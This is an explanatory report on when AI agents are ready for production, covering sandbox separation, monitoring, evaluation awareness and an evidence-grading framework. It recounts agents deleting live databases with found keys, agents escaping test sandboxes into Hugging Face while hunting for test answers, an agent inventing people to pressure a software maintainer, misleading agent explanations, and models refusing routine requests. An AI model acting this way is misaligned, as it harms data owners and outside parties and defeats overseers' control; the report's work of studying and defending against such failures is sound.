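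The entries are also an uneven sample. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the main AI incident databases draw on news reports, so they include dramatic deletions but miss those that a company quietly repaired. Kumar and colleagues point out that vendors with good disclosure programmes are more visible than secretive ones, and that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Of the 336 events in their catalogue in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% did real harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%, so it depends heavily on who publishes. Cyera and the companies of Kumar's team sell security products, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

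Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents that met their criteria in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase is ambiguous, because far more people may have been using agents by 2026 and more journalists may have been looking for accidents.

Surveys measure the share of companies that had an incident, not the share of tasks that led to one. Two thirds of organisations had a security incident related to AI agents within a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, which reports on research by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security. A company with one incident in a million tasks counts the same in that figure as a company with an incident every day.

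### What "too soon" means

An agent has entered production too soon if it has more authority than the evidence supports, if nobody has tested a way to reverse its mistakes, or if nobody is in a position to stop it. Time spent in testing is a poor guide to whether an agent is ready. An agent that can only read fault reports might reasonably enter production on its first day, while one that can delete databases might not be ready after a year.

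Replit's agent clearly had too much authority. After nine days of building an app with it, Lemkin had evidence that it could write code and that it ignored instructions, but neither was a reason to give it write access to the live data. At AWS, the engineer's permissions were broader than Amazon expected, so nobody could have judged whether the evidence about Kiro justified them.

Evidence can also go out of date. Nolan reports that when the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website, it deleted the live site and a database holding years of course material. The agent was trying to remove duplicates, but a set-up mistake on Grigorev's new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. A long record of successful updates from the old laptop would have been weak evidence that an update from the new one was safe.

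A company can't count on a recovery method that no one has used. TV4 learned that a backup had failed only when it needed it. The agent's false answer nearly led Lemkin to give up on a recovery method that worked, and Grigorev needed help from AWS's support staff. A company can find such problems earlier by deliberately deleting a copy of its system and timing the recovery. The result also gives it a realistic cost per error for a calculation like the wholesaler's.

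Useful supervision requires a point at which the agent has to stop, and enough time for someone to read what it proposes. Lemkin was in conversation with the agent for days, but it could run destructive commands without waiting for approval. Grigorev later wrote of having "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make the changes and carry them out. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had stopped reviewing AI-written code.

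Adding instructions is a weak substitute for these protections. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message for the rebuilds that each model failed most often, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Adding a warning after each tool result, naming the hazard and its consequence, worked better. It cut harm to 1 run in 40 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs for the other models. But someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning, and Lemkin did not know that the database was shared.

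### The case against waiting

Keeping an agent out of production delays its benefits, such as the wholesaler's $30,000 a month. Even after losing the database, Grigorev told Nolan that AI assistants are "saving a lot of time". The AWS outage affected one minor service in one region, and a company might accept an occasional failure of that size if its agents saved thousands of hours elsewhere. The argument for earlier deployment is strongest when the harm is small and reversible, and it doesn't justify risking the only copy of anything.

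The benefits can also be smaller than they first appear. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took most of the time the AI had saved them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share may be lower now.

Safeguards also reduce the benefits. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user approve the agents' actions, none of the five models caused any harm. But one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a safeguard. A company that insists on approving every action may conclude that an agent is useless when the approvals are causing it to fail.

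Some evidence supports Amazon's argument that ordinary access errors would have caused the same harm. No agent was involved in the loss of the Swedish season. In the rebuilds, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%.

None of this establishes that agents and people are equally likely to make the mistake. Wang and colleagues tested models but not human engineers, so their study gives no human harm rate to compare with the models' rates. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. To test that, the company would have to compare the share of production changes that went wrong with and without agents.

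An agent with the same error rate as an engineer would still be riskier, because it makes many more changes. At one destructive error per 5,000 changes, an engineer who makes 50 changes a month would cause one about every eight years, while an agent that makes 10,000 changes a month would cause two every month.

If faulty access was the main cause, that is a reason to fix the access before giving it to an agent. Separate databases and a second reviewer protect a company from careless employees as well as from agents. They also allow the company to put an agent into production earlier, with narrow permissions that widen in stages, because the agent's first serious mistake is less likely to affect anything the company can't restore.

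## What keeps a test environment separate, and how has the separation failed?

A test environment is separate only if nothing the agent can reach from it leads back to the live system. For the invoice agent, a company has to separate data, credentials, network access, user identities, connected outside services and backups. It also needs a way to monitor the agent and stop it. Several of the failures companies disclosed in 2026 began with a connection that the people responsible did not know about.

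### The six separations

The sandbox needs its own copy of the ledger and supplier list, in its own database. If it writes to the live database, as Replit's preview did, every test entry changes the real records. Even with separate databases, if someone imports test entries into the live ledger, the next payment run may pay an invoice that a tester invented.

Each credential should work in only one environment. The invoice agent's sandbox key should open the test ledger but not the live one. A common mistake is for a developer to leave a production key in a file the agent can read. Because the accounting system checks only the key, the agent can then change live records without leaving the sandbox. Narrow permissions limit the damage if a key is exposed. For example, a key that can only read invoices can't be used to delete them.

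Network rules control which other computers the agent can contact. The safest setting blocks all but a short list of them. This also makes a stray key less dangerous, because the agent can't use it on a system it can't reach. With an open connection, the invoice agent could log in to a real supplier's ordering site, or follow instructions in a forged invoice to send the supplier list to a stranger. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test the hacking skills of its unreleased models to allow no internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model, and someone has to verify this before every evaluation.

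The test agent should have its own account, which exists only in the sandbox. If it uses the login of a clerk who also works in the live system, it has all the clerk's access there. The logs record both the agent's and the clerk's actions under the clerk's name, so an auditor can't tell which of them approved a payment. Because they share a login, the company also can't shut out the agent without shutting out the clerk.

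The invoice agent also depends on outside services, such as a mailbox and a bank connection. In a sandbox, these should be dummies or test versions from the service provider. If the ledger is a copy but the mailbox is real, the agent may email real suppliers about invented invoices. Services inside the company need the same attention, because a document store shared by the sandbox and production can become a path from one to the other.

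The company should keep backups of the live ledger where the agent's credentials can't reach them, preferably under a separate account. Otherwise a single deletion can remove both the ledger and its backups. The company should also store the sandbox's backups apart from the live ones, or someone may mistakenly restore test invoices into the real accounts.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

Any of these barriers can fail unnoticed, so someone has to compare what the agent does with what its job requires. An invoice agent has no reason to contact an unfamiliar server or search a colleague's files for passwords. Refused attempts are also worth recording, because an agent that has tried to access the live ledger ten times and failed has done no harm yet, but will succeed if anyone loosens the permissions.

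The mechanism for stopping an agent must be outside the agent's control and end its access as well as its conversation. If a supervisor only closes the chat window, a payment already in the queue may still go out. Cancelling the agent's keys and holding the queue would prevent that. Without live monitoring, an agent that starts emailing suppliers at midnight can continue until someone reads the log in the morning.

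### PocketOS and the key that reached production

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine job in staging when a credential didn't match. It found another key in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web addresses for its services, without realising that it could also delete stored data. The agent used the key to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system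 didn't require confirmation.

The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

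Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Earlier coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), described the loss as it stood when Crane first wrote about it, which could leave readers thinking the data was permanently lost.

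Both sides support the central facts. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's own version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that an agent found a key on the customer's computer and used it to delete a production volume. The key gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. The nine seconds, the staging job, the mismatched credential and the disruption to rental firms come mainly from Crane's version, and nothing in Railway's contradicts them.

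The agent's reason for the deletion is much less certain. When Crane asked why it had done it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, like the explanation Replit's agent gave.

The two companies also disagree about the key. Crane writes that Railway's keys could not be limited by environment, resource or type of action. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a key to one project or one environment, but the option was not obvious during setup. Both accounts may fit what a customer experienced. A staging-only key would have prevented this deletion. Crane's complaint about actions is stronger, because most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a key works, not what it can do there.

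### What the staging label protected

Calling the environment "staging" did not by itself protect production in this case. Railway's system would have accepted the deletion from any computer that held the key. The staging environment protected PocketOS from errors the agent might make with staging's own credentials, such as spoiling a test record, but not from misuse of a key that also gave access to production. If the agent's explanation is right, the label even did some harm, because the agent took it to mean that a deletion would affect only staging.

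Other controls could have reduced the damage despite the stray key. A network rule could have blocked the agent from Railway's management system. A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but it extended that delay to the older API the agent used only days after the incident. The live data did stay separate from Railway's own disaster backups, which it keeps at another site. PocketOS could not access those backups, so it had to wait for Railway.

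A company can check its own sandbox for the same gap. A technician lists every credential the invoice agent's account can read, including those in old files, and tries each one on a harmless production request, such as looking up a supplier's name, to check that production rejects it.

### OpenAI's agents break out of containment

Three months after the PocketOS failure, frontier AI laboratories began to disclose failures of their own. Most happened during tests of hacking ability, which laboratories run before releasing a model to find out how much it could help an attacker. The agent typically has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do, including things it would normally refuse.

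In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that had no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. OpenAI had checked the sandbox, but the sandbox relied on a shared internal service with undiscovered flaws. Agents that should have been working separately also used the service to exchange messages.

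The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer material the agents reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

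Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI set off the investigation that traced the attack to the company's own models, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. OpenAI could have known sooner, because one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand how serious that was.

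### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests, had left the environment connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, so the models did not have to escape. Because their instructions stated that they had no internet access, the models generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

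In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps to explain why nobody found them earlier. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Reviewers would have needed about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Spot checks are reasonable for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, but they are likely to miss rare and serious ones.

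Meta had a similar incident. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a configuration error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular described it as the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, not an escape from a sandbox. The supplier's mistake also affected a third laboratory, OpenAI (2026), which reported that its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests because a fictional target shared the site's name.

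Google became the fourth laboratory to confirm an incident in tests run by Irregular. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May and that Google learned of them in late July but did not think they required public disclosure. Google confirmed them in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few laboratories without a disclosed lapse. Meta's case also became public through the press (Fortune, 2026), so the lack of a disclosure is poor evidence that a company's tests stayed contained.

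More disclosures followed in October. The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent them heavy traffic, according to a dated list kept by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website.

### Internet access on purpose

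The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

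Agents went out of scope in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with five other models. These percentages are unreliable as general failure rates because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended more on human vigilance than on a technical barrier. It was also unsure whether the agents understood that their targets were real, and later replayed the scenario to examine this.

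AISI's instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. By then the activity had lasted up to three days. The sandbox had protected AISI's other systems as intended, but not people outside AISI.

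### Was missing monitoring the common failure?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly grouped these incidents together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he distinguishes OpenAI's breakout from the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta and from AISI's deliberate one. He says "you just don't test without monitoring," and in his view nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these incidents.

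The organisations' reports largely support him. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally relied on checking samples afterwards, and AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. But OpenAI's staff missed a warning in May, which suggests that detection is not enough unless someone recognises what an alert means and has the authority to stop the test.

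Monitoring also has to catch a problem before the damage is done. Under OpenAI's new rules, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. An hour would have been soon enough for an intrusion that lasted days, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. For an action that fast, the system has to block the request before it runs or make the result reversible.

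Many of the agents were also stuck. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to finish without going out of scope. Some of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their simulated target, and the PocketOS agent had run into a credential that didn't work. Being stuck doesn't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to finish properly. But testers can check how the invoice agent reacts to being stuck by giving it an invoice from a supplier whose record it has no permission to open, and seeing whether it asks for help or looks for another way in.

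Researchers disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of agents going rogue hides the decisions people made when setting up the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers chose routes their operators had not authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

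Anthropic changed its explanation of its three incidents. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. A month later, in a review of those incidents and AISI's, it blamed operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better. In the incident with the live database, the model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, whereas a newer model in another incident stopped when it realised the same thing.

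### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development work over safety. The company said it was responding both to Hugging Face and to signs it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

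OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems, so that a single breach should not give access to both. It extended live monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. For a company whose agent costs $1,000 a month to run, monitoring at a similar proportion would add $200 a month, which is small compared with the cost of losing a ledger.

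Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers. A new monitor blocks an attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that each task is solvable and state what is out of bounds. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can turn out to be false, as it did in July.

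A second layer of protection helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a mistake leaves one sandbox in 100 open to the internet, and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an agent could leave unnoticed from one sandbox in 1,000. But if the monitor runs only on sandboxes the operator has marked as connected, it will miss every accidental connection, and the rate goes back to one in 100.

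AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. These changes limit what testers can learn, because tests of an agent without internet access can't show everything a real attacker could do with it.

### How a customer's preview differs

The laboratory tests are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave. The testers asked the models to hack, switched off safeguards that customers normally get, and in some cases let the models work on one problem for days. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* likewise notes that AISI's results don't establish that the companies' products behave this way in routine business use.

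The safeguards appear to make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. In some comparisons, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. Both claims come from the developers themselves and concern hacking tasks, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for invoices.

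The PocketOS incident is closer to what a customer should expect. The company was using a commercial product for routine work, and the agent needed no hacking skill because it had found a valid key. Safeguards that look for cyberattacks may not flag an authorised request to delete a database. A customer's sandbox is also likely to be closer to valuable data than a laboratory's, since it often contains copied records and shares a network with the live accounts.

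Some early-adopter partners work under conditions similar to those in the laboratories. Anthropic gives a few of them models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work, and in August it was preparing separate rules for partners using Mythos 5. Those partners need a sealed network and a monitor that can stop a run. A company testing an invoice agent with the normal safeguards should start by searching its sandbox for keys that give access to the live ledger.

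## What do sandbox results say about behaviour in production?

A sandbox result records what an agent did under the sandbox's conditions, and it predicts behaviour in production only where the conditions match. Fidelity is how closely a test environment resembles production in the respects that matter to a claim. Invented invoices are faithful enough to show whether the invoice agent adds up tax correctly, but they reveal much less about how it handles a supplier who sends the same bill three times with a different covering note each time.

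The measures that make a sandbox safe usually make it less realistic. A dummy mailbox protects real suppliers, but it lacks the spam, replies and forwarded messages that surround real invoices. Adding them improves the test but gives the agent more ways to do harm. AISI accepted that tradeoff when it gave its test agents open internet access in July 2026.

### What carries over and what does not

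Sandbox tests are good at showing whether a function works. If the agent enters a credit note as a charge in the sandbox, it will probably do the same in production, because the same software is reading the same kind of document. Permission tests also carry over well if production has the same settings, because the accounting system blocks forbidden actions, such as deleting a supplier, whatever the agent chooses to do. A known attack, such as a forged invoice, that fools the agent in the sandbox is likely to fool it in the live mailbox too, since the model receives the same text in both.

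Failures in a sandbox are generally better evidence of how an agent will behave in production than successes are. An agent that rejects fifty forged invoices might still accept the next one, but accepting even one proves that it has a weakness. The exception is a failure that the sandbox itself causes, such as when an agent gives up because the dummy bank never replies.

Real users are harder to reproduce. Testers know what the agent is for and phrase their requests accordingly, but a sales manager may forward it a chain of twelve emails with the words "can you sort this". New attackers are even harder to reproduce, because a fraudster can study the live agent's replies and adjust the next forgery. A sandbox that handles one invoice at a time also won't reveal mistakes caused by heavy load. At the end of the month, hundreds of invoices may arrive in an hour, the ledger slows down, and an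 agent that receives no confirmation may enter the same bill again.

A two-week trial can't include changes that take months. Suppliers redesign their invoices, the vendor updates the model, and the employees who check the drafts may become less careful as they come to trust the agent.

A company can partly correct for live data being messier than sandbox data. Suppose the agent gets 1% of clean invoices wrong and 20% of smudged or handwritten ones. If 95% of the sandbox invoices are clean, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. If only 70% of the live invoices are clean, the rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20%, or 6.7%. On 10,000 invoices a month, the same agent would make 670 mistakes instead of 195. A company that records errors by type of invoice can recalculate the overall rate for its live mix, but it will have no error rate for types that never appeared in the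 sandbox.

### From a result to a claim

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), published in June by three researchers at Fujitsu, gives a method for deciding how much can be concluded from a sandbox result. It treats a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts. For the invoice agent, the system under test is the agent with its model version, instructions and permissions. The environment is the copied ledger, the supplier list and the dummy mailbox. The boundary is the separate keys and network rules that keep the agent away from the live accounts. Testers control the inputs, such as a duplicate invoice or a smudged scan. Monitors record each tool call and ledger entry, and interventions let someone pause the agent or cancel its key. The saved evidence includes the invoices, the correct answers, the logs and the software versions. The last part is residual risk, which is whatever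 the controls leave open, such as a leak of copied bank details.

Suppose the agent enters 980 of 1,000 copied invoices correctly. This is a fact about the sandbox. Turning it into a claim about production requires six kinds of assumption:

- **Fidelity:** the sandbox reproduces the things that affect the result. The scans, for instance, pass through the same text-recognition service as live ones.
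- **Coverage:** the 1,000 invoices include the kinds that cause trouble.
- **Observability:** the testers could see every error. They compared the ledger with known answers and did not rely on the agent's own report.
- **Containment:** the controls limit the harm the agent can do while it runs.
- **Transfer:** there is a reason to expect next month's live invoices to resemble last month's copies.
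- **Governance:** somebody with the authority to decide has reviewed the evidence.

Singh and colleagues then divide the evidence into fifteen dimensions, including observability, reproducibility, containment, realistic timing and resistance to deliberate attacks. Several, such as the behaviour of motors and machinery, concern robots and factories, so they are irrelevant to invoices. A reviewer grades each relevant dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent. If the evidence is too unclear to grade, it counts as absent when the reviewer decides what to claim.

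The central rule is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence. This can be written as L(D) = min e(d), where D is the claim, e(d) is the grade on dimension d, and the minimum covers every dimension whose failure alone would defeat the claim. The grades are ranks and can't be averaged, so three strong grades don't make up for one that is absent.

One of the paper's four worked examples is a tool-using agent tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two research environments with imitation websites and software tools. High task success there supports the claim that the agent completes tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox. It doesn't show that the agent can safely use real accounts, because there is no evidence that permission checks would contain it there. Complete logs and fixed task versions earn the test strong grades for observability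 and reproducibility, but its grades for attack testing and the transfer of consequences are weak if the testers left out prompt injection and actions that can't be undone.

### The invoice agent's weakest evidence

The same steps work for the invoice agent. Suppose the company wants to claim that the agent can enter invoices in the live ledger without a person checking each one. The grades below are invented but typical of a careful first trial.

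| Evidence the claim needs | What the company has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A full log, and a comparison of every entry with the correct one | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Saved invoices, instructions and software versions, with repeat runs | Strong |
| Fidelity of the incoming work | Real invoices from last month, but pasted in by hand | Moderate |
| Attack testing | Five forged invoices written by the finance team | Weak |
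| Transfer to live work | No comparison with results on live invoices | Weak |
| Containment of live authority | No test of what the production key can do | Absent |

The weakest item of evidence is graded "absent", so the company can't yet support the claim, despite the 98% success rate. Running another 10,000 copied invoices would not help, because it would only add to evidence that is already stronger than that item.

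The easiest fix is to test the production key. A technician tries to use it for things the agent should never do, such as releasing a payment to a dummy account, and checks that the system refuses. The technician then cancels the key and confirms that access ends. If both checks succeed, the rating for containment rises to strong and the limit on the claim rises to weak. Attack testing and transfer then share the lowest rating, so the company has to improve both before the limit rises again.

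Alternatively, the company could change the claim by having the agent only draft entries and an employee approve each one. The agent's accuracy then matters less to safety, and the company mainly needs evidence that the agent can't post an entry itself and that the employee catches its mistakes. Singh and colleagues warn that a robot's safety monitor gives little independent protection if it relies on the same sensors as the system it watches. An employee who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice has a similar problem, because a forged document that misleads the agent will also make the summary wrong.

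An agent's grade can also be misleadingly high. If the agent can open the file of correct answers, its 98% may measure only how well it copies. This is a realistic worry because, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents went looking for the solutions to their test. The answer file should therefore be as inaccessible to the agent as the live ledger.

The framework is mainly useful for deciding what to test next. It doesn't produce a failure rate, and the paper contains no new experiments. The result depends on judgement, since someone has to choose the necessary dimensions and assign the grades. Singh and colleagues forbid leaving out a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient, but two honest reviewers could still disagree. Even strong grades on every dimension wouldn't prove a claim, because parts that work separately can fail in combination.

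The rule is also strict. Under it, three of the four deployment claims in the worked examples come out as weak and one as absent. When the researchers graded whole families of sandboxes, mostly for physical systems such as vehicles and factories, no family received a strong grade for evidence that its results match the real world. A company that waited for strong evidence on every dimension might never release anything. A more practical way to use the rule is to match the claim to the evidence, starting with a narrow claim.

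### How far test scores and real work diverge

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was an attempt to build tests from work that companies need done. It uses 94 tasks, collected in April from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. The tasks keep the vague wording of the original requests, and the information is often scattered across PDFs and spreadsheets. Experts in each field helped set the marking criteria. Many older tests instead use finished work, such as a software fault that someone has already fixed, with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check.

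The researchers ran six models through four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, about 11 points lower. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. For a buyer, testing the model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the product, and a good result in one department is weak evidence of how the product will perform in another.

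Newer models would probably score higher. The scores are also sandbox results, since the agents worked in isolated containers on tasks taken out of the companies' systems. They show that realistic work is difficult for agents, but not how an agent's sandbox score compares with its record on live work.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen of them (63%) had little confidence that updating the model improved their product. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their agents, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The survey is small, but it suggests that many vendors could not fill in the table above for their own products.

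Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why scores on standard tests can overstate how useful an agent is. Test designers often aim to compare a model with earlier models rather than with human workers. They also favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch's tasks instead require the model to find background information, use tools and meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

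In November, Epoch ran six models through this work, and none met that standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares the two models that lead Epoch's index of standard test results. They are roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's own work Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A company choosing between them by the index would have missed this 17-point gap. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent mark its own trial.

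The gap doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results from another test of professional work, with 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers in fields such as finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that test, although it did badly at software engineering. Both tests aim to represent real work, but they rank different models first because they cover different work. A wholesaler would learn more about an invoice agent by testing it on a few hundred of the company's own past invoices than by reading either ranking.

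### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Even a sandbox with realistic data can mislead if the agent can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. This can happen without any wish to deceive. Training may have taught the model to be especially careful in situations that look like tests, and that care may not extend to ordinary work.

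Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models can tell simulated transcripts from real ones. They took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, had a model summarise the tasks, and reran those tasks in a simulator. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best of the three Claude models they compared was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and most did worse than chance.

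The models did much better with transcripts from sabotage tests, in which a model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to undermine safety research. They could distinguish these transcripts from ordinary use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns an obviously fake reply, from awareness that comes from the task, which can look like a test however realistic the environment is.

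Some models also said, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Across the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Opus 4.5. A model can mention the possibility without believing it, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

The researchers found no sabotage, but they cautioned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the tests. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused two genuine requests from AISI's own researchers. One was a routine request to format text that happened to describe the test scenarios.

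Later results are similar. In a follow-up covering Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. This was most common in the highest-stakes scenarios, such as those where the model could resist being shut down.

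Suspecting a test won't help the invoice agent read a smudged scan, so ordinary error rates are fairly safe from this problem. A test that offers the agent an easy way to hide a mistake or exceed its permissions is more exposed, because it looks like the kind of test that laboratories run.

### AISI's replay of its July incident

In October, UK AISI published an investigation of the incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the investigation, and the accompanying technical report describes the experiments. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day.

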